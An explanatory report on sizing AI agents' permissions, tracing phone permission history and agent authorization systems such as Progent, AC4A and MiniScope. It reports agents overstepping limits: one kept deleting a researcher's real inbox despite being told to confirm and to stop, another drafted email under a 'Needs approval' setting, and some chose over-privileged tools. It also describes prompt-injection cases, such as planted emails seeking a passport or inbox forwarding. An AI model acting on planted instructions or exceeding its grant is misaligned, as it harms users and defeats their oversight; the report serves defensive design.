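# Choosing how broad or narrow an AI agent's permissions should be

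## What a permission for an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. Someone has to give it permission before it can read mail, edit files or spend money. With a broad permission, the agent rarely has to interrupt the user, but the permission also allows actions the user would refuse. A narrow permission can block those actions, but it leads to more questions and more refusals, and people who face many questions often stop reading them.

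The model only produces text. It acts by requesting tools by name from the software around it, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment service. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a flight. The agent works out that it needs a travel-reservation tool, takes the dates from the request and the user's name and date of birth from its memory, perhaps asks for a card number, and makes the booking.

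A tool call is a request from an agent to an outside program. The software running the agent shows the model a list of tools with descriptions, and the model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in details such as a recipient or an amount. The software executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before it chooses the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts every such request as a tool call, whether it opens a message or deletes one. The paper argues that software should check authority at each call, because that is when the model's text affects the world.

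A grant is a recorded permission that states what the agent may do, to what, and for how long. It differs from an instruction typed to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the model's input, and no software outside the model enforced it. When a grant is enforced, a separate program intercepts each call and blocks any that the grant does not cover, regardless of the model's reasoning.

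### Least privilege

Grants vary in granularity, from coarse ones that cover many actions to fine-grained ones that cover few. The traditional advice in computer security is to keep grants fine-grained. In the classic statement of this advice, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from mistakes, since a program can only do harm with the privileges it holds. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights in that clerk's charge. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches the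 right manager.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired the principle of least privilege with a default of no access. A mistaken refusal soon draws a complaint, but access granted by mistake may go unnoticed for years.

In practice, permissions are often broader than the task requires. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents receive authority once per session, for every tool that the connected servers expose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites similar excess in ordinary computing. Accounts used 1% of the permissions they held in one vendor's analysis of cloud services, and 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub held more than they needed. The paper also cites a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than the job required in over 30% of cases. This result matters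 most here because an agent may well use spare authority that would mostly lie idle in an ordinary account.

### The five parts

At its simplest, a permission for an agent pairs a resource with an action, as in the access-control system described in *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on an agent with access to a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The user granted read access to the calendar for June 2026, so the agent could look up free days in June. Its call for July failed because the grant covered only June, and its attempt to add an event on 29 June failed because the grant covered only reading. Sharma and Grossman call the resource and action boundaries orthogonal, meaning that a user can widen either one without changing the other.

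The action and the resource only partly describe an agent's permission. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) classified threats to a user's data on phones and in browsers by when an access happened, who gained access, and what content they obtained. A usable description of an agent's permission therefore has five parts: the action, the resource, the recipient or purpose, the duration, and who decides whether a given call goes ahead.

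The recipient matters most for money and personal data. OAuth is the standard through which a user gives a program limited access to an account on another service. Its original permissions could express read access to a profile, but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, added a format that can. Its sample payment grant specifies the amount, the payee and the payee's bank account. In this format, a single entry that lists the actions "read, write" and the data "contacts, photos" allows all four combinations, so a user who wants the program only to read contacts and write photos needs two entries.

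A limit on purpose is harder to enforce than a limit on recipients. Software can check an account number against the one in the grant, but a person or model has to judge whether a message serves "planning the trip". People may also disagree about which recipients to allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule would stop a traveller from sending them to a small specialist agency, and it would still allow sharing for a traveller who never wants them shared.

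A permission can last for a single use, for one session, or permanently. In Sharma and Grossman's system, permissions last until someone removes them. Sharma and Grossman warn that a user who lets the agent change one event on a certain day also lets it delete a different event on that day later. This permission covers only a single day's events, but it is still too broad because it never expires and because "write" access includes both changing and deleting. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

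Permission for a call may come from the user, a rule set in advance, or a second model that reviews each call. This part of a permission ranges from coarse, where one decision covers every call, to fine, where each call gets its own. Under AP2, the user can approve the exact basket and price of a purchase, or set constraints beforehand and let the agent sign for any purchase that meets them. A setting's label does not always show who decides. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in mid-2026 with a permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request.

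In principle, each of the five parts can be coarse or fine independently of the other four, but products do not always offer the choice. Sharma and Grossman's system, for example, does not yet have a direct way to allow a checkout only if it costs less than 200 dollars.

### A flight to book

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book my flight to the conference in Lisbon, and tell Marta when I land." The assistant has access to the user's mail, calendar, payment card and passport scan. The conference runs from 12 to 14 May, and Marta is a colleague. The first row below is a coarse grant for this task, and the other four rows together make up a fine one.

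| | Action | Resource | Recipient or purpose | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse grant | Anything the tools can do | Mail, calendar, card, passport scan | Anyone, for any task | Until the user revokes it | The user, once, at set-up |
| Fine: calendar | Read | 10 to 16 May | Choosing the flight | Until the booking is complete | Standing rule: allow |
| Fine: card | Pay once, up to €400 | One named card | The airline, for one return ticket | Today | The user, at checkout |
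| Fine: passport | Read the number and expiry date | Passport scan | The airline's booking form | One use | The user, at checkout |
| Fine: mail | Send one message with the arrival time | The user's mail account | Marta | One day after booking | Standing rule: allow |

The coarse grant, in the first row, allows the whole task and much else. Sharma and Grossman mention that a well-meaning agent told to find a good flight might buy it, and that one told to find room in a calendar might delete events to make room. The coarse grant allows both. Under the fine grant, the agent can only read the calendar, and no payment goes through until the user has seen the checkout.

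Each part of the permission can change without changing the others. If the card row said "any merchant" instead of the airline, the assistant could still pay only once, only today and only up to €400, and the user would still see the checkout. But the money could go to a fake booking site that looks convincing on the screen.

### Two errors and an interruption

A grant can allow something the user would refuse, or block something the user wants. The fine grant above risks the second error. It does not let the assistant read mail, so if the organisers have emailed to say that the conference has moved by a day, the assistant will book around the wrong dates. Adding a right to search the whole mailbox would fix that, but it would also give the assistant access to years of private correspondence when it needs only one message.

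Asking the user avoids some errors of both kinds but adds a third problem, interruption. In Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day, which took them 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. That is bearable once, but less so for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. Roesner and colleagues described a further problem on phones and browsers. Prompts about things users already intend to do seem pointless, and people who see many of them learn to ignore the next one. Asking too often can therefore bring back the first kind of error.

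Yan separately measured the share of unwanted actions blocked, the share of necessary actions completed, the number of prompts, and the time they took. The first two are worth separating because a system that refused everything would block every unwanted action but complete none of the necessary ones.

Overreach is an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, but users do not always object to it. Yan scored actions against the assigned task, so phoning the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach because nobody had requested a call. Yet 30 of the 34 people who ruled on every action allowed it. Some may have clicked without reading, but it is plausible that most did not mind. A user who has asked for an airport ride may also want a say before the agent pays for it, even though the payment is part of the task. A count of overreach therefore probably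 overstates how often an agent does something its user would refuse, while a count of refusals at the prompt probably understates it.

### Why agents are harder than apps

Phone apps ask for permissions either all at once at installation or one at a time, when the app first needs them. Wu and colleagues argue that neither pattern suits an agent. To ask for permissions at installation, the developer must know what the program will need, but an agent finds out what it needs as it works. The Lisbon assistant may discover only on the airline's last form that it has to supply a passport expiry date. Anyone writing its permissions beforehand must either leave out the passport and risk a failed booking, or include it for every trip, even when it isn't needed.

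Asking for permission when a resource is needed works for an app that uses only a few. An agent may need several pieces of personal data to book one flight, and if it stops to ask for each, the user gains little by delegating the task. The tools agents use are also numerous and unfamiliar. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Yan notes that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match what it does. Wu and colleagues describe a faulty or deceptive travel tool that directs the agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight, where no airline needs one.

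Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which has no close counterpart in phone apps. An agent's model takes in the user's instructions and the text it finds along the way as one stream, so an outsider can plant instructions in that text and the agent may follow them. An email to the Lisbon traveller might say that the airline needs a copy of the passport at a certain address, and the assistant might send it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real authority whom a stranger can talk into misusing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's warning that the problem may never go away entirely.

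Developers have reduced the risk of prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results from August, one GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. When attackers placed instructions in content the agent was processing, between 2.94% and 3.77% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Those rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly, for example by sending fifty emails. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

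Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which a stranger uses text to make the agent act with the user's authority. On this view, the grant limits what the stranger can make the agent do, provided that software outside the model enforces it. Under the coarse grant, the planted email can get the assistant to send the passport scan anywhere. Under the fine grant, the assistant can enter the passport number only in the airline's form and can write only to Marta. The attacker could still get it to pick a worse flight or give Marta the wrong arrival time, because the grant allows both.

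## From install-time lists to single resources on Android and iOS

The smallest amount of access that a phone user can grant an app has shrunk over about fifteen years. In 2011, Android users had to accept every permission an app requested or go without the app. By 2026, they could share just two phone numbers from an address book of four hundred.

### One list at installation

Early versions of Android used install-time permissions. A developer declared the permissions an app needed in a file inside the app, and Android showed the user that list on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. The stated reason for asking only at installation was that too many prompts make people "start saying 'OK' to any dialog that is shown". Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) was probably the first study to measure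 how many people read and understood them.

Felt and colleagues ran two studies in autumn 2011 so that they could check the results of each against the other. They surveyed 308 Android users, whom they recruited through advertisements inside apps and compensated with a free music download. They also interviewed 25 users in a coffee shop. These users thought the interview was about choosing apps, and each installed a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud. After each user passed the permission page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

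In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked. Ten others knew about the list but skipped it, including three who said they used to read it, and ten did not know it existed. The similar rates of reported and observed behavior make the figure more believable, although a sample of 24 is consistent with any true rate from 5% to 37%. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

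Few people understood the permissions they read. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from a pool of eleven, about what a permission allowed. Only 8 of 302 people, about 3%, got all three right. That figure understates what users knew, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard 21% of answers were right, but 53% contained at least one correct option. The coffee-shop participants did somewhat better, correctly explaining an average of 39% of the permissions of an app they already used.

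In many of the mistakes, people thought a permission allowed more than it did. Android printed a category heading in large type above the name of each permission. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it could make calls. One participant saw the heading "Personal Information" above access to contacts and thought the app could read his passwords.

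When the researchers asked participants whether one of their own apps could send text messages, only 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. One participant who got it wrong had done some Android development. He didn't know whether texting had its own permission, so he assumed that other permissions on the list covered it. Users need to know which other permissions exist to understand what a narrow one leaves out, and hardly anyone can remember all 134.

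The list still helped a few people. Five of the 25 could give details of an app they had rejected because of its permissions, though two of those five understood very little of what they had read. Only two people in the group paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

Felt and colleagues recommended a shorter list that described risks and left out harmless permissions. They advised against letting users accept or refuse each permission separately until people understood permissions better. Until then, they wrote, the choice would "add complexity to the user interface without increasing user control".

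### One question for each group

By 2012, iOS already prompted users the first time an app tried to use a resource such as their location, as Roesner and colleagues described that year. Android adopted runtime permissions in version 6.0, in 2015. Users could then refuse an app's request for location, keep the app, and change their answer later in the settings.

Android 6 sorted sensitive permissions into nine groups, including contacts, calendar, location and text messages, and asked one question for each group an app needed. If the user let an app read contacts and the app later requested the right to change them, Android granted that right without asking again. Android no longer asked about permissions that Google considered low-risk, such as internet access.

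Permission groups addressed some of the complaints from 2012. Nine groups are easier to remember than 134 permissions, and the wording on the screen now matched the grant more closely. A user who assumed that "access your contacts" included editing them was now right. However, users could not let an app read their contacts without also letting it edit them.

Android 6 changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the narrower requests helped. Each prompt covered one permission group instead of the whole list. Prompts also appeared during use, when the user could often see why the app requested the resource, and users could refuse without losing the app. Any of these changes could affect how people answer. To isolate the effect of narrower requests, a researcher would have to hold the rest constant, for example by asking about groups one at a time during installation.

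Some evidence suggests that people use the finer control. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, put a monitoring app on the phones of 132 Android users, most of them young Europeans. For two weeks, the app recorded the permissions of their installed apps every two hours and asked users why when a permission changed. People mostly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions that an app did not need for its main function. They often withdrew several at one sitting.

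The old list did not let users withdraw permissions selectively like this. The pattern suggests that users can recognise a permission an app could do without. They may not need to understand it in the way the 2012 quiz required, since a person who cannot define a permission may still notice that the app works without it. However, recent versions of Android automatically withdraw permissions from unused apps, and Prange and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have made some of the changes they recorded. This could inflate the finding about rarely used apps in particular.

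### Dividing the resource

Permission groups applied to whole resources, so an app could access all of a user's contacts or none. Starting in 2020, Apple and Google let users give apps access to only part of a resource.

| Resource | Broad grant | Narrow grant | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, by accuracy | Exact position | Approximate area | iOS 14 (2020) | Android 12 (2021) |
| Photos | Whole library | Photos the user picks | iOS 14 (2020) | Android 13 (2022) |
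| Location, for one task | Exact position whenever the app is open | Exact position for one session, after a tap | iOS 15 (2021) | Android 17 (2026) |
| Contacts | Whole address book | Contacts the user picks | iOS 18 (2024) | Android 17 (2026) |

An Apple engineer told developers in 2020 that iOS 13 users could deny an app their location, share it only while using the app, or share it at any time. These options limit when an app learns the location. iOS 14 also let users choose between sharing their exact location and an approximate one, and Android 12 followed a year later. An approximate location is enough for many purposes. Google's *Minimum Scope*, which sets location rules for Google Play apps, mentions weather forecasts, city news and a list of a bank's three nearest branches. Walking directions to one of those branches require the exact location.

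Deciding how large an approximate area should be turned out to be difficult. Android used a fixed grid of squares about 2 km wide. Google's *Redefining location privacy* points out that in a thinly populated area such a square might contain only a handful of people, so the approximate location could come close to identifying someone. Android 17 uses larger areas where fewer people live. The old squares were all the same size, but they gave a city resident far more privacy than a farmer. Limiting access to "one file" has the same weakness, since a file may hold a shopping list or a complete medical history.

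Photos once had no protection, but users can now choose which ones an app sees. Felt and colleagues found that any Android app could view or edit the photo library without a permission. According to heise online's *Android 17 gets new contact selection for more data protection*, Google introduced a photo picker with Android 13 in 2022. With a picker, the operating system displays the library in its own window, the user taps some photos, and the app receives only those. The app needs no permission for the library because it never sees the rest. iOS 14 also lets the user select a set of photos that the app can keep reading.

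The option to share only some contacts came later. Android Authority noted that Apple had changed iOS a year before news of Google's contact picker emerged. Google's *Contact picker* explains that an app used to receive the entire address book even if it needed only one person's number. With the picker in Android 17, the user chooses which contacts to share, and the app can request particular fields, such as email addresses, instead of the full record. Access is temporary, but the app can save what it receives.

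These pickers protect even people who pay no attention to permissions, because an app that holds two phone numbers cannot leak the other 398. That protection follows from the design, but the effect on people's choices is less certain. The contact picker limits which contacts and fields an app can read and for how long, and at the same time it replaces a yes-or-no question with a selection. Google says its new location controls help users make clearer choices, but its announcements of the picker and the location button include no figures on whether people share less or abandon fewer tasks.

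A narrow option also does nothing if apps ignore it. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature* (2025) pointed out that developers would be free to keep requesting the whole address book. The article compared Google's picker, which works only in apps whose developers have adopted it, with a feature of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. The GrapheneOS feature lets the user limit what any existing app sees, down to a single number for one contact, without the developer's help.

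Google responded by changing its store's rules. In April 2026, *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* (Manuel, 2026) announced that apps which use contacts for sharing or invitations would have to adopt the picker. A developer who wants the full list must submit a declaration explaining why the app needs it. The June edition of Google's developer newsletter gave a start date of 28 October 2026. Google's policy timeline now gives 27 January 2027, as does *Android 17* (Guyot, 2026), so the requirement is not yet in force.

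Google is now dividing the right to edit contacts as well. At present, an app that adds one person needs the same permission as an app that rewrites the whole address book. *Android is locking down permissions* (Schenck, 2026) reports a warning from Google's Mishaal Rahman that an app could replace saved details with false ones to set up a scam in which a stranger poses as a relative. Apps built for Android 18 will be able to request the right to add or edit a single contact. Contact managers, which have good reason to change many contacts at once, will get a separate permission. The danger here depends more on how many contacts an app can change than on the more obvious distinction between reading and writing.

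### When a tap is the permission

A picker gives an app a narrow permission without requiring the user to approve a request. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed this approach for all of a user's resources and called it user-driven access control. Pressing a camera button in a messaging app already shows that the user wants to take a picture. An ordinary operating system cannot use that information, because the app draws the button and the system cannot identify its purpose. The user therefore has to approve camera access separately, either at installation or in a prompt.

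In Roesner and colleagues' design, the operating system supplies a button, called an access control gadget, and the app reserves a space for it on the screen. When the user presses a camera button, a trusted part of the system takes the photo and passes only that photo to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot take another picture later on its own. Choosing a file works the same way, and so does a keyboard shortcut such as Ctrl-V, which gives the app what is on the clipboard at that moment.

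People already seem to expect their actions in an app to control what it can access. In a survey of 186 people, five in six of them men, most believed that an app could not use a resource until they had pressed the relevant button. Android then let an app with the permission use the resource at any time.

The scheme fails if an app can trick the user into pressing the button or can press it itself. In the prototype that Roesner and colleagues built, a button works only when it is fully visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app cannot move it under a finger that is about to tap. No app can generate clicks for another. Developers can adjust a button's colour and size, but any larger change needs a review. Labels matter because people mostly go by them. In an experiment with 139 people, some buttons had false labels, and the attack worked in 87% of trials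 even though trustworthy text beside the cursor gave the buttons' real function.

Apple and Google have since built similar buttons for location. Apple's *CLLocationButton* describes a button, introduced with iOS 15, that gives an app the user's location once, with a request for confirmation on the first tap. Google's version first appeared in a test release in March 2026, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 3 gives you better control over your location privacy* (2026). Developers can change its colours and shape and choose a label from a fixed list, but must keep the location icon. On Android 16 and earlier, a tap brings up the old prompt.

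Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 and found 143 cases of apps using a resource such as the camera, location or contacts. In 89 of them, or 62%, the access followed directly from something the user did, so that action alone could have granted it. Another 31 served purposes such as advertising, or had no purpose the researchers could identify. Excluding those 31, the share rises to 79%.

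The remaining 23 cases involved no tap by the user. A weather app updates the user's location in the background, and an antivirus app checks text messages as they arrive. For regular tasks, such as a backup every twelve hours, Roesner and colleagues suggested a gadget with which the user sets a time or place in advance. They concluded that only 5 of the 100 apps needed permanent access. Google's location button doesn't cover background use either, because it works only while the app is open, so an app that reminds someone to buy milk when they reach the shop still needs a broader permission.

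Agents have this problem far more often than the apps of 2011 did, because they do most of their work after the user's last tap. The traveller going to Lisbon could attach the passport scan to the request, which would give the assistant access to only that file. But if the assistant discovers partway through the booking that it needs the passport, it has to prompt the user or rely on a permission granted earlier.

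An agent that operates a phone or computer by clicking on the screen could press the gadget itself. If the system treats the agent's clicks as the user's, a planted email that misleads the agent can also get it to press the gadget. If the system ignores those clicks, the agent has to stop at every gadget. Android 17 also lets developers offer their apps' functions to AI agents as tools, which the agents can call without pressing a gadget.

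Taps can still cover the beginning and end of a task, when the user chooses the files and confirms the payment. A single "Book my trip" button might cover the middle too, by granting access to the calendar, the card and the passport together. Roesner and colleagues allowed combined buttons, such as one that takes a photo and records where the user took it. They limited these to a fixed set that only the system's maker could extend, because an app that needed just the camera might otherwise bundle in everything else. Only 5% of the apps they studied used any combination, and they found just three kinds, so a fixed set was enough. An agent may need a different combination for almost every request, so someone would have to decide what each new button covers before the user could safely press it.

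## Whole accounts, tools and single resources as units for agents

On a phone, Apple or Google decides how much each permission covers. But an agent works with many services at once, and each service divides up access in its own way. The software that runs the agent may add further limits. Four units of permission are in use or under development, listed here from coarse to fine: an account-wide scope, a tool, a tool with limits on its arguments (the details filled in for each call), and a named resource. The table shows how each could let the Lisbon assistant add a flight on 11 May to the user's calendar.

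| Unit | Grant | What else the grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide scope | View and edit events on all calendars | Deleting any event in any year |
| Tool | Use the "create event" tool | Adding events on any date and inviting anyone |
| Tool with limits on its arguments | Use "create event" only for 11 May and without guests | Adding other events on 11 May |
| Named resource | Create events on 11 May, with any tool | Adding other events on 11 May, with guests |

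### Permission for a whole account

An OAuth scope is a permission that a service issues to an outside program. It covers a set of methods, or requests the program can make on the user's behalf. To connect an agent to Google Calendar, the user signs in on Google's page and approves the scopes. Google then gives the program a temporary token, so the program never needs the password.

The broadest Google Calendar scope lets a program "see, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access". Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will work. One narrower scope only allows viewing events, but it still covers every event on every calendar, because most scopes limit actions and types of data rather than individual items. One exception lets a program create extra calendars and manage the events on those. With only that scope, the Lisbon assistant could record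 the flight without having access to the user's other events, but it couldn't check whether the user was free.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 methods, 17 for Google Calendar's 37, and 84 for Slack's 247. The paper also compares the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's tools needed with those requested when a user connected a service. Six of the connections requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods could change and delete mail, although ChatGPT described the connection as read-only. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connections requested nothing extra. In all six cases of excess access, narrower scopes were available but the developer had not used them. The companies may have changed these connections since 2025.

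### Tools and their arguments

The software that runs an agent can withhold a tool, such as "delete event", even when the account's scope would allow the action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common agent-building toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). By default, all three let the developer choose the agent's tools but don't check the details of each call before running it, so an agent with a payment tool can try to pay anyone any amount.

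Agents often choose a stronger tool even when a weaker one is available, so adding a weaker tool is not enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that safety training does not reliably prevent this choice. The developer has to remove the stronger tool or limit how the agent can use it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts tool calls based on their arguments. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient or a maximum number of emails. Ordinary code checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

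In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The agent has to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent looks up the account name, the rule for Slack messages narrows to that recipient. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt and the agent goes on to post the summary.

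A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of changes did in the tests.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though every expansion of the rules was approved in the test. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, based on the user's original request, which alone cut the share to 2.5%.

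A simpler defence, which could only block or allow whole tools, removed those a task did not seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks, and the agent completed fewer tasks. This is good evidence for checking the arguments of tool calls, although Progent's developers ran the comparison and used an older model, GPT-4o. Like any grant of permissions, Progent's rules cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

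### How AC4A checks access to a resource

A rule that limits a tool's arguments applies only to that tool, so if three tools can change a calendar, someone has to write the limit three times. In AC4A, Sharma and Grossman attach permissions to the resource instead, so a grant covering one day of the calendar applies to every tool that can reach that day.

In AC4A, the developer of each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading January 2026. Access to a year includes all its months and days. A wildcard can stand for any value, so one permission can cover January of every year. The tree for a credit card has separate branches for the security code, the expiry date and the transactions, so an agent could check whether a refund had arrived without seeing the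 security code.

When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and checks it in four steps:

1. A function written by the application's developer translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs.
2. AC4A finds the existing grants for the same action.
3. It subtracts each grant in turn from what the call needs, using a second function from the developer.
4. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. If anything remains, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user the missing part.

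Suppose the user has granted read access to January 2026. A call for events from 1 to 31 January needs read access to that month. Subtracting the granted access from the required access leaves nothing, so the call succeeds.

An agent with permission for January might make a call covering 1 January to 15 February. If the developer's function works in days, AC4A blocks the whole call, including the January part, and shows the 15 missing days. If the function instead rounds the request up to whole months, the missing part is all of February, and a user who grants it gives the agent 13 more days than it needs.

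AC4A checks permissions separately for each action, so a grant to read the January calendar does not cover a request to add an event on 20 January.

The result depends on the developer's two functions, which AC4A trusts. If the subtraction leaves too much, AC4A blocks the agent unnecessarily. For example, a grant for a card's five latest transactions might already include every payment made in January, but a conservative function may still treat a request for January's payments as uncovered. If the subtraction removes something that no grant covers, the agent gets access without permission. Even when the check is correct, the agent can learn more than the user intended. An agent allowed to read only this week's events can see that a meeting repeats weekly and infer that it will happen next week.

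For agents that use a browser, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent isn't allowed to see. Parts missing from the file stay visible, because a page can have thousands of elements and most are harmless. This departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access, since a forgotten entry exposes data instead of causing a refusal.

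### Finding the smallest set of scopes

AC4A enforces permissions but does not determine which ones a task should have. MiniScope determines which OAuth scopes a task should have. The agent submits a plan listing its calls, and MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that allows them all. It then asks the user to approve any scopes not already granted.

The choice of scope is not obvious because scopes overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that programs can reach 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods by more than one route through its hierarchy of scopes. Documentation from Nylas, a company that connects software to calendars and mail, lists four scopes that each let a program read events.

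MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each scope *v*, the variable *x(v)* is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise. The penalty for selecting a scope is the number of methods it allows.

- **Objective:** minimise the sum of cost(*v*) × *x(v)* over all scopes.
- **Constraint:** for each call in the plan, select at least one scope that allows it.

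Suppose the Lisbon assistant needs to read the user's events and the calendar's time zone. The table lists five of Google's scopes, with costs invented for the example.

| Variable | Scope | Cost | Read events | Read time zone | Add an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | View events | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| b | View calendar properties | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| c | View everything in any calendar | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
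| d | View and edit events | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| e | Full access | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The problem is then to minimise 4a + 2b + 15c + 10d + 35e, where every variable is 0 or 1, subject to:

- a + c + d + e ≥ 1, so that the assistant can read events
- b + c + e ≥ 1, so that it can read the time zone

The cheapest solution sets a and b to 1, for a cost of 6. Scope c would also be enough, but it costs 15.

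If the user also wants the flight in the calendar, there is a third constraint, d + e ≥ 1. The lowest possible weighted total is now 12, with b and d set to 1. A simpler method that combines the narrowest scope for each call would select a, b and d, for a total of 16, although d already allows everything that a does.

MiniScope's objective is flawed because it counts a method twice when two scopes share it. If two narrow scopes allow eight and seven methods and share five, they allow 10 methods together, but the objective counts 15. MiniScope would therefore select a single scope that allows 12 methods over the two narrow ones.

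Even the best choice of permissions can be no narrower than the scopes the service offers. To add one flight to a calendar, the assistant receives the right to edit every event on every calendar. Zhu and colleagues deliberately accepted these broad permissions because they thought detailed questions about each resource could overwhelm users. In their simulation of three months of Gmail requests, with a language model playing a security-conscious user, approving scopes took about a quarter as many confirmations as approving individual methods. Real people might answer confirmation requests less carefully than the model did.

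A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu counted one grant as smaller than another only if the other allowed everything it did. By this standard, 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables had no single smallest grant. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3%.

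For one such task, reading details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, either of two scopes is enough. The first allows 286 methods across 10 services, including 144 that can make changes. The second allows 565 methods across 27 services, but only 61 can make changes. MiniScope's rule would select the first because it allows fewer methods, but a user who is mainly worried about damage might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing both to whoever approves the request, which would suit a company's administrator better than a traveller booking a flight. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, not from records of agents at work, so the percentages do not show how often users would face this choice.

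Language models have also become better at selecting permissions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often requested more than a plan needed, especially when a service had a deep hierarchy of scopes. A year later, Xu gave six leading models lists of grants that were all sufficient for a task. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, the models chose a grant that could not be made smaller. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list did at least as well on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a request.

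An agent that discovers what it needs as it works may lose little by asking for access gradually. In Xu's test of 23,448 artificial tasks on Google services, a program that took the narrowest available grant at each step almost always ended with the smallest grant for the whole task. Xu could not run the same test on Microsoft's tables.

### What research systems and products offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research systems that let users influence an agent's permissions, including AC4A, MiniScope and Progent. They classified each system by how users state their wishes, how the software turns those wishes into rules, and what enforces the rules. Users may state nothing, write in ordinary language, choose from fixed options, or write structured rules or programs. Enforcement may depend on the agent's cooperation, a second model, ordinary code, or the user's answer to each prompt.

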